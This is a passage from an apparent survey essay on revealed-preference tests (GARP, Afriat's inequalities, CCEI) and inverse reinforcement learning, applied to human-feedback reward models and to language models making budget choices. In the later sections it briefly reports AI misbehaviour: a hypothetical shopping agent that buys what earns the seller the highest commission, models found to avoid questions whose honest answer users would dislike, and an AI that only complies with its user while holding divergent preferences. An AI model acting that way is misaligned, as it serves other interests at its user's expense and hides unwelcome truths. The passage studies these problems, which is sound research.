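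Some agents face budgets that aren't straight lines. For these, Krishnamurthy uses a theorem that Forges and Minelli published in 2009. It replaces the cost difference pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) in Afriat's inequalities with an increasing function gⱼ(x) that is zero at the agent's choice and no more than zero for everything else the agent could have chosen. GARP carries over, and the inequalities are still linear in the unknown numbers. Suppose a shopper has 10 units of money and 10 hours, and the two goods cost (1,2) in money and (2,1) in hours. Then

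g(a,b) = max{a + 2b, 2a + b} − 10.

With a single purchase, g itself is a utility function that explains the choice. It isn't concave, so Afriat's guarantee of a concave function no longer holds.

Observers also measure the agent's responses with error. Krishnamurthy builds on Fleissig and Whitney's test by comparing T, the amount their test adds to every cost difference, with M, the largest distortion that measurement errors alone cause in any cost difference. If the agent maximizes utility, T can't be larger than M. The analyst simulates the errors and rejects maximization if M exceeds T in fewer than, say, 5% of the simulations. This keeps the chance of rejecting a true maximizer at or below 5%.

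For the two inconsistent purchases from before, (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1), T is 2. If each measured quantity has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, M exceeds 2 about 3.5% of the time, and the analyst rejects maximization. With a standard deviation of 0.4, M exceeds 2 about 11% of the time, so errors remain a plausible explanation for the inconsistency.

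The aircraft can choose its manoeuvres to increase the test's power. Krishnamurthy's algorithm shifts all the probes slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, estimates how often a non-maximizer would pass in each case, and moves the probes in the direction with the lower pass rate. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best set of probes.

### One function or a set

*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) combines Afriat's theorem with IRL differently. Its algorithm, PEARL, first checks whether the data satisfy GARP and, if they don't, adjusts them using Afriat's efficiency index. It then fits a single utility function. For each purchase, it finds the cheapest bundle that the current function ranks at least as high as the one bought. If the function is right, that bundle costs exactly what the shopper spent. PEARL adjusts the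 function's parameters to reduce any difference.

The function can be a neural network, which Grześkiewicz makes concave and increasing by restricting its weights and using concave activation functions. She tested it on simulated shoppers with Cobb–Douglas utility, a standard form under which a shopper spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. The table compares its typical error in predicted quantities (root mean squared error) with that of XGBoost, the most accurate of the seven general-purpose prediction methods in these comparisons.

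| Simulated data | PEARL, network | PEARL, Cobb–Douglas | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 goods, no noise | 0.009 | 0.002 | 1.984 |
| 10 goods, no noise | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.299 |
| 5 goods, noisy purchases | 0.830 | 2.664 | 2.107 |
| 5 goods, tastes correlated with prices | 3.065 | 4.530 | 3.846 |

The comparison favours PEARL, because the simulated shoppers maximize utility and XGBoost doesn't use that fact. Even so, the network's advantage is small when tastes and prices move together, which is common in real markets. The Cobb–Douglas version assumes the correct form of utility, but it does worse than XGBoost with five goods and either kind of disturbance. PEARL also doesn't allow for changing preferences or show which other functions would fit equally well.

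Some recent work in IRL keeps the whole set instead. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set as all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. In the gamble example, it contains every reward function with r(B) between 0.3 and 0.5 in the chosen units. If the units aren't fixed, it also contains all constant rewards, so it is never empty. Afriat's inequalities, by contrast, have no solution when a shopper fails GARP. The feasible set can't show in this way that an expert isn't optimizing.

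The definition extends to experts who fall short of the optimum by an amount in a known range. If the agent in the gamble example may lose up to 0.1 per step, accepting at 0.5 shows only that r(B) is at most 0.6, and refusing at 0.3 shows only that it is at least 0.2, so the interval for r(B) doubles in width. If we know the expert's loss is above zero, we can rule out constant rewards, since no policy loses anything under them.

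*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) aims to recover the true set of rewards from several demonstrators, none of them optimal. *Reward Compatibility* proposes grading rewards by how close the expert comes to the optimum under each one. Like the CCEI, this replaces a yes-or-no answer with a degree.

### Mistakes from limited attention

Some apparent mistakes may be rational if attention takes effort. Caplin and Dean's 2015 test covers people who decide how carefully to examine a situation before acting. The analyst records how often a person takes each action in each situation, across several decision problems. The test requires each action to be the best one given what the person has learned. It also requires that swapping the levels of attention between problems would not raise the total payoff, a condition called "no improving attention cycles".

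Suppose a person does two tasks, each of which involves sorting items into two equally common types. A correct answer earns 1 in the first task and 2 in the second. The person is right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second, so the expected payoffs add up to 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.3. The person fails the test because swapping the two levels of attention would give 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 for the same total attention.

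Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) proved that this condition is a special case of GARP. It amounts to Afriat's inequalities for nonlinear budgets with all the multipliers λ equal. Caplin and Dean's test is stricter because it requires payoffs to have the same weight, relative to the cost of attention, in every task. If the multipliers can differ, the person in the example passes, because a payoff in the first task can then have at least twice the weight of the same payoff in the second.

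The test assumes the analyst knows the payoffs. If both the payoffs and the cost of attention are unknown, any behaviour is consistent with a constant payoff and a zero cost of attention. Krishnamurthy excludes this case by requiring the inequalities to hold by a margin.

### When the way of choosing is unknown

All these methods assume something about how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward function from how the agent pursues it, because many combinations of the two produce exactly the same policy.

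The gambling agent shows why. It accepted the gamble at q = 0.5 and refused it at q = 0.3, which fits an agent that maximizes expected reward with r(B) = 0.4. It also fits an agent that minimizes expected reward when the rewards are reversed, with A worth 0, B worth 0.6 and C worth 1. The gamble's expected reward is then 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.7 at q = 0.3, so the minimizer prefers the gamble to B at q = 0.5 but not at q = 0.3. The agent's choices therefore don't show whether someone who wanted to help it should steer it towards A or C.

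A less extreme alternative is an agent that acts as if every chance of reaching A were 40% lower than it is. This agent treats 0.5 as 0.3 and 0.3 as 0.18, so r(B) must be between 0.18 and 0.3. Observing more gambles would not reveal whether the agent is biased. For example, an unbiased agent with r(B) = 0.4 and a biased one with r(B) = 0.24 both switch from refusing to accepting at q = 0.4, but a gamble at q = 0.3 would benefit the biased agent and harm the unbiased one.

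Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. "Minimize" is about as simple an instruction as "maximize", and reversing a reward function adds almost no complexity. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that can't come from observation alone.

This result also applies to GARP. Passing GARP shows that some utility function explains the choices, but not that the function describes what is good for the person. Someone who always overestimates how much they will enjoy sweets can pass, and the recovered utility function will include the mistake. "More is better" is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It rules out a shopper who minimizes a reversed utility function, but not one with consistent biases.

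A GARP failure can also have more than one explanation. The shopper who bought (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1) may have swapped the two price labels both times. At the prices the shopper believed, each purchase cost 8 and the other bundle cost 10, so there is no contradiction. GARP can reject the combination of a stable utility function and correctly perceived budgets, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

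### Inferring rewards from people who are still learning

The practical reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume something about the chooser and work out how much the observer can then infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) does this for people who don't yet know what they like, such as someone trying out genres on a film service. Such a person's full record could fail a GARP test because the early experiments contradict the later choices, even if their underlying tastes never changed.

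One of their assumptions is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that the average reward it loses by not always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that it is the one the learner took last. The total loss from these predictions is at most slightly more than the learner's own. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the full reward function, because a learner who settles on action A early may never show how actions B and C compare.

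The other assumption lets us infer more. A Boltzmann learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), where β measures how reliably it picks the better action, and its estimates approach the true rewards. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model that AI developers use for pairwise human feedback. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.4 and 0, and β is 5. Once the learner knows the rewards, it chooses A about 94.6% of the time, B 4.7% and C 0.6%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of A's frequency to B's is 3, and dividing this by β gives the difference between their rewards, 0.6.

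The learner's rare choices of B and C make this possible, since a learner who never chose them would reveal only that A is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error shrinks to zero as the record grows, because the early experiments become a smaller share of the record. The observer has to know β, and also has to fix the sum of the rewards because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the choices.

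The method also assumes that β isn't negative. A learner with β = −5 and rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 for A, B and C would produce the same choice frequencies. The record can't rule out this learner, so the conclusion that A is the best option rather than the worst comes from the assumption.

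## Using the method on human feedback and on AI systems

Developers who train language models on human feedback show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. These choices involve no prices or budgets. The developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to many such comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. They usually fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their scores.

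### Cycles in pairwise comparisons

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The log-odds of 73% are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is therefore about 1 above B's and 2 above C's. A gap of 2 implies that people should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4, and no three rewards can produce all three percentages.

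According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), one reward scale fits the comparisons exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, so no single scale fits exactly. The condition is necessary because reward differences around a cycle always cancel. It is sufficient because the rewards can be built from the log-odds. One answer gets a reward of zero, and each of the others gets the sum of the log-odds along any path to it from that answer. If all cycles sum to zero, every path to the same answer gives the same total. The rewards are unique apart from a constant added to all of them.

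The cycle condition tests whether a Bradley–Terry reward can explain pairwise feedback, much as GARP tests whether a utility function can explain purchases, but it is stricter. The majorities in the example rank A above B and B above C without contradiction, so a utility function that only had to match the order would fit. A Bradley–Terry reward also has to match the size of each majority. As with budgets that never cross, some data can't fail the test. If nobody compares A with C, there is no cycle, and a Bradley–Terry reward can fit any percentages for the other two pairs.

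Developers can fit the model even when the condition fails. If each pair in the example gets the same number of votes, the best fit predicts 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C. This puts A, B and C in the right order, but all three percentages are wrong.

A failure doesn't show that any individual is inconsistent, because reward models usually pool the votes of many people. If three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* therefore treats reward learning as a problem of social choice, the theory of combining individual preferences into a collective one, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model fails some of that theory's basic axioms.

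### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing studies another source of cycles, the limited attention people give each comparison. In his model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward that a person would see after careful thought, β is the attention the pair gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the longer answer.

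If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the cycle condition holds and attention only rescales the rewards, but the condition generally fails when β varies. The example could arise if the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and people give full attention (β = 1) to the first two comparisons but much less (β = 0.2) to A against C. The log-odds for A against C are then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which gives the observed 60%.

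A nearly even vote can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better but the other's flaw is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent explanation. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Even finding out which answer is better can take many more votes. When the difference is small and raters give it a fifth as much attention, the minimum number of votes needed rises about 25-fold.

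The fitted model can even reverse a ranking that the majority gets right in every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are still 2, 1 and 0, and people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The best fit gives B a higher reward than A and predicts that B will win 53% of the comparisons between them, because B's large margin over C, where the difference was easy to see, outweighs its loss to A. A language model trained on this reward would learn to prefer B to A.

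Choices can also pass the cycle test when the fitted reward doesn't match what people value. If people add a fixed bonus to the reward of each answer in a familiar format, every cycle still sums to zero, but the fitted reward includes the bonus. Xing proves that if defaults can differ from pair to pair, any rewards can explain any set of percentages. More observations of the same kind don't help identify the right rewards, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result on irrational agents.

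Xing looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no single scale can reproduce made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. If one scale had generated the votes, sampling noise would have produced a share of 2.5% on average, and a share of at least 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations.

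The cycles are therefore probably real, but they are small, and a single scale still describes these votes well. The evidence for the cycles weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. The result also does not show that attention causes the cycles, because the votes pool many people and prompts.

Response times might help distinguish close answers from hidden differences. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried some information about the size of the difference, but a single choice carried almost none. It is an open question whether this holds for people judging long written answers, since a slow response may just reflect a long text.

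### Language models as the choosers

Economists have also tested language models on budget choices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly drawn sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were risky assets, payments at different dates, payments to different people, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions, and gave the same kind of task to 347 people.

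The average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four versions, higher than the human subjects' average. But it dropped significantly when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were identical. It also dropped when the model had to pick from 11 listed bundles.

A chooser can score high on this task without thinking much about prices. One that always spends 50 points on each good satisfies GARP, because equal spending maximizes the product of the two quantities.

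*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with four models. In choices about risk, GPT and DeepSeek averaged a CCEI of 1.000, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953. Averages in comparable human experiments ranged from 0.881 to 0.980. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted GARP and the CCEI to moral questions by repeatedly giving models the same survey with different, overlapping sets of permitted answers.

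In a 2025 study by Wen, cited by Andrews, telling a model to act as, say, a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. A CCEI for "GPT" is therefore better read as a score for one version of a model under one prompt.

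All of these studies apply GARP or a direct adaptation of it. Other studies drop the budgets and use different choice models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and measured how often choices among three tasks formed a cycle.

More capable models had fewer cycles. On question-answering tasks, the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67. Some of this could come from weaker models that tend to pick options by their position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for question-answering tasks but only −0.25 for workplace tasks, which could easily be chance.

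*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Every model chose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk when one was available, and their choices rarely formed cycles. Their rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences depended on the other options. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the first two often changed the odds between those two. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92.

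In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and decisions, then estimate the losses for different outcomes that best explain those decisions. This is also a discrete-choice method and doesn't test GARP.

### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews proposes using the CCEI to train models as well as to test them. A developer would assign the model a role, ask it to divide budgets at many different prices, and add 1 − CCEI to the training loss. Nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong, because the test only compares the model's choices with each other. The developer can also describe the same budget in several ways, so that training penalizes a model whose choices change with the wording, as GPT-3.5's did. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for budgets on which the first is likely to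 choose inconsistently.

The penalty does not measure whether the choices serve a good objective, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model may have a terrible one. For example, a shopping agent that always bought whatever earned the seller the highest commission would satisfy GARP and pay no penalty, at its user's expense. Wang and colleagues found a real preference that a developer might not want to make more consistent. All 20 of their models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome. On average, a question with this feature would lose about six in seven comparisons with an otherwise equal question.

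Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object in *GARP-EFM* that the penalty may interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways and that the developer has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that CCEI scores depend heavily on how the experimenter measures them.

The researchers instead built GARP into the training data. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model, on purchases by 50,000 simulated consumers. For each new set of prices, a program drew a random bundle that used up the budget and redrew it if it contradicted the consumer's earlier purchases. Because of Afriat's theorem, the researchers did not have to specify a utility function for any consumer.

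The fine-tuned model was then tested on 154 real people who had each made 50 choices among three goods. Given a person's first 35 choices, it predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original Chronos-2, and the next 5 to 15 with 17 to 18% less. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training helped with people who were only roughly consistent. For 33 people, though, its predictions over the next ten choices were worse than the original model's.

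It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from GARP. The model also learns from the simulated purchases that spending has to add up to the budget and that the same money buys less at a higher price. Fine-tuning a second copy on random purchases that use up the budget but violate GARP would separate the two effects, but Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model only with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses.

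### Whose preferences an AI's choices follow

An AI agent that shops for a user can choose consistently and still pursue goals other than the user's. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) separates two reasons why its choices might match the user's. The AI may have the same preferences (alignment), or it may defer to the user despite having different ones (compliance). The difference matters because a compliant AI might choose badly for the user if it stopped deferring, while an aligned AI would still choose well.

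In Suleymanov's model, the AI follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. Both sets of preferences obey Luce's rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to menus of more than two options. Each option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all options on the menu. Under this rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. In a mixture of two different Luce choosers, these odds generally change with the menu, and Suleymanov uses the changes to measure α.

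In his example, an analyst sees how often the user and the AI choose each of three options:

| Menu | User's choices | AI's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A and B only | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The user's odds between A and B are 3 to 2 on both menus. The AI's odds are even on the first menu and 7 to 8 on the second, so its choices can't come from a single set of Luce weights. To measure the shift, multiply the AI's share for A on the long menu by its share for B on the short one, and subtract the same product with A and B exchanged:

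(1/3)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 1/45.

Next, do the same with the AI's shares on the long menu and the user's on the short one, then with the user's on the long menu and the AI's on the short one, and add the results:

(1/3)(2/5) − (1/3)(3/5) + (1/2)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 2/45.

Suleymanov proves that the first number divided by the second is α, which is 1/2 here. The AI follows the user half of the time.

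Subtracting the user's half from the AI's choices on the long menu leaves the AI's own preferences. On its own, the AI would choose A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2, the reverse of the user's ranking. The two opposite rankings cancel out, so the AI chooses all three options equally often and appears indifferent.

If the AI's choices are identical to the user's, the method can't distinguish alignment from compliance. If the analyst sees only the AI's choices, swapping the user's and the AI's preferences and replacing α with 1 − α gives the same data. With at least four options, the analyst can usually still recover both sets of preferences and see how much they differ, but can't tell which set is the user's.

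Buchanan and Foster found that an irrelevant third option often shifts a language model's odds even when no user is involved. An analyst who applied Suleymanov's formula there could mistake this sensitivity to the menu for a hidden second set of preferences. The laboratory version partly guards against this mistake, because the ratio must give the same α for every pair of menus on which the AI's odds shift. If it varies, the analyst should reject the model behind the formula and not report an α.

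### Whether preferences are the right target

All of this work treats choices as evidence of what someone wants, and choices can be better evidence than the person's own description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 choose on behalf of experimental subjects, using either instructions the subject had written or a record of the subject's past choices. Two past choices were enough to match the subject's decisions as often as the written instructions did, mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. The study measured success by whether Claude chose what the subject would have chosen, so an agent that copied a subject's mistakes would also score well.

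The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice can't be interpreted without knowing the menu and the motive. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. The guest consistently wants an apple, but not if it is the last one. The choices look inconsistent because the first implies a preference for no apple over an apple, and the second implies the reverse.

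An analyst can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there are others" as different goods. But if every change of menu creates new goods, no set of choices can fail the test. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, because the choices alone don't show this. Human feedback has the same problem. An annotator may pick the more cautious answer because the guidelines require it, and that vote looks the same as one from an annotator who likes caution.

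Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI developers should stop equating values with preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons as the situation demands, so preferences change with context and over time. A single utility function also requires that a person can rank every pair of options, but some values may have no common measure.

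This gives a third explanation for the nearly even vote, besides the two answers being close in value or hard to tell apart. Each answer may be better in a way that people can't weigh against the other, as when one is more honest and the other is kinder. Slightly improving one answer would help to identify such cases, because the improvement should tip the choice of someone who is exactly indifferent but may make no difference to someone who can't compare the two.

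Tan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate these standards. They accept learning from rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

Researchers in the field often equate values with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never define values. The 82% figure probably overstates how common this is across the field, because the sample came from papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on learning from human feedback.

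A defender of preferences can accept much of this criticism. Choices can be evidence about values without being the same thing, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about a fever. Some of the other objections are reasons to improve the models more than reasons to change the target. Tan and colleagues themselves list utilities with several dimensions, or with ranges in place of single numbers, as ways to represent options that a person can't rank. Afriat's method already leaves bundles unranked when the purchases don't show which one the shopper prefers, although it assumes that the shopper has a complete ranking.

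These replies don't answer the objection that some preferences are bad to satisfy. A user's choices may consistently show a wish to harm someone, and a better estimate of that wish gives an assistant no reason to help. Role-based standards can rule out such help. But people also disagree about standards, and settling the disagreement by majority vote can produce the same kind of cycle as with the three annotators, even if each person is reasonable.
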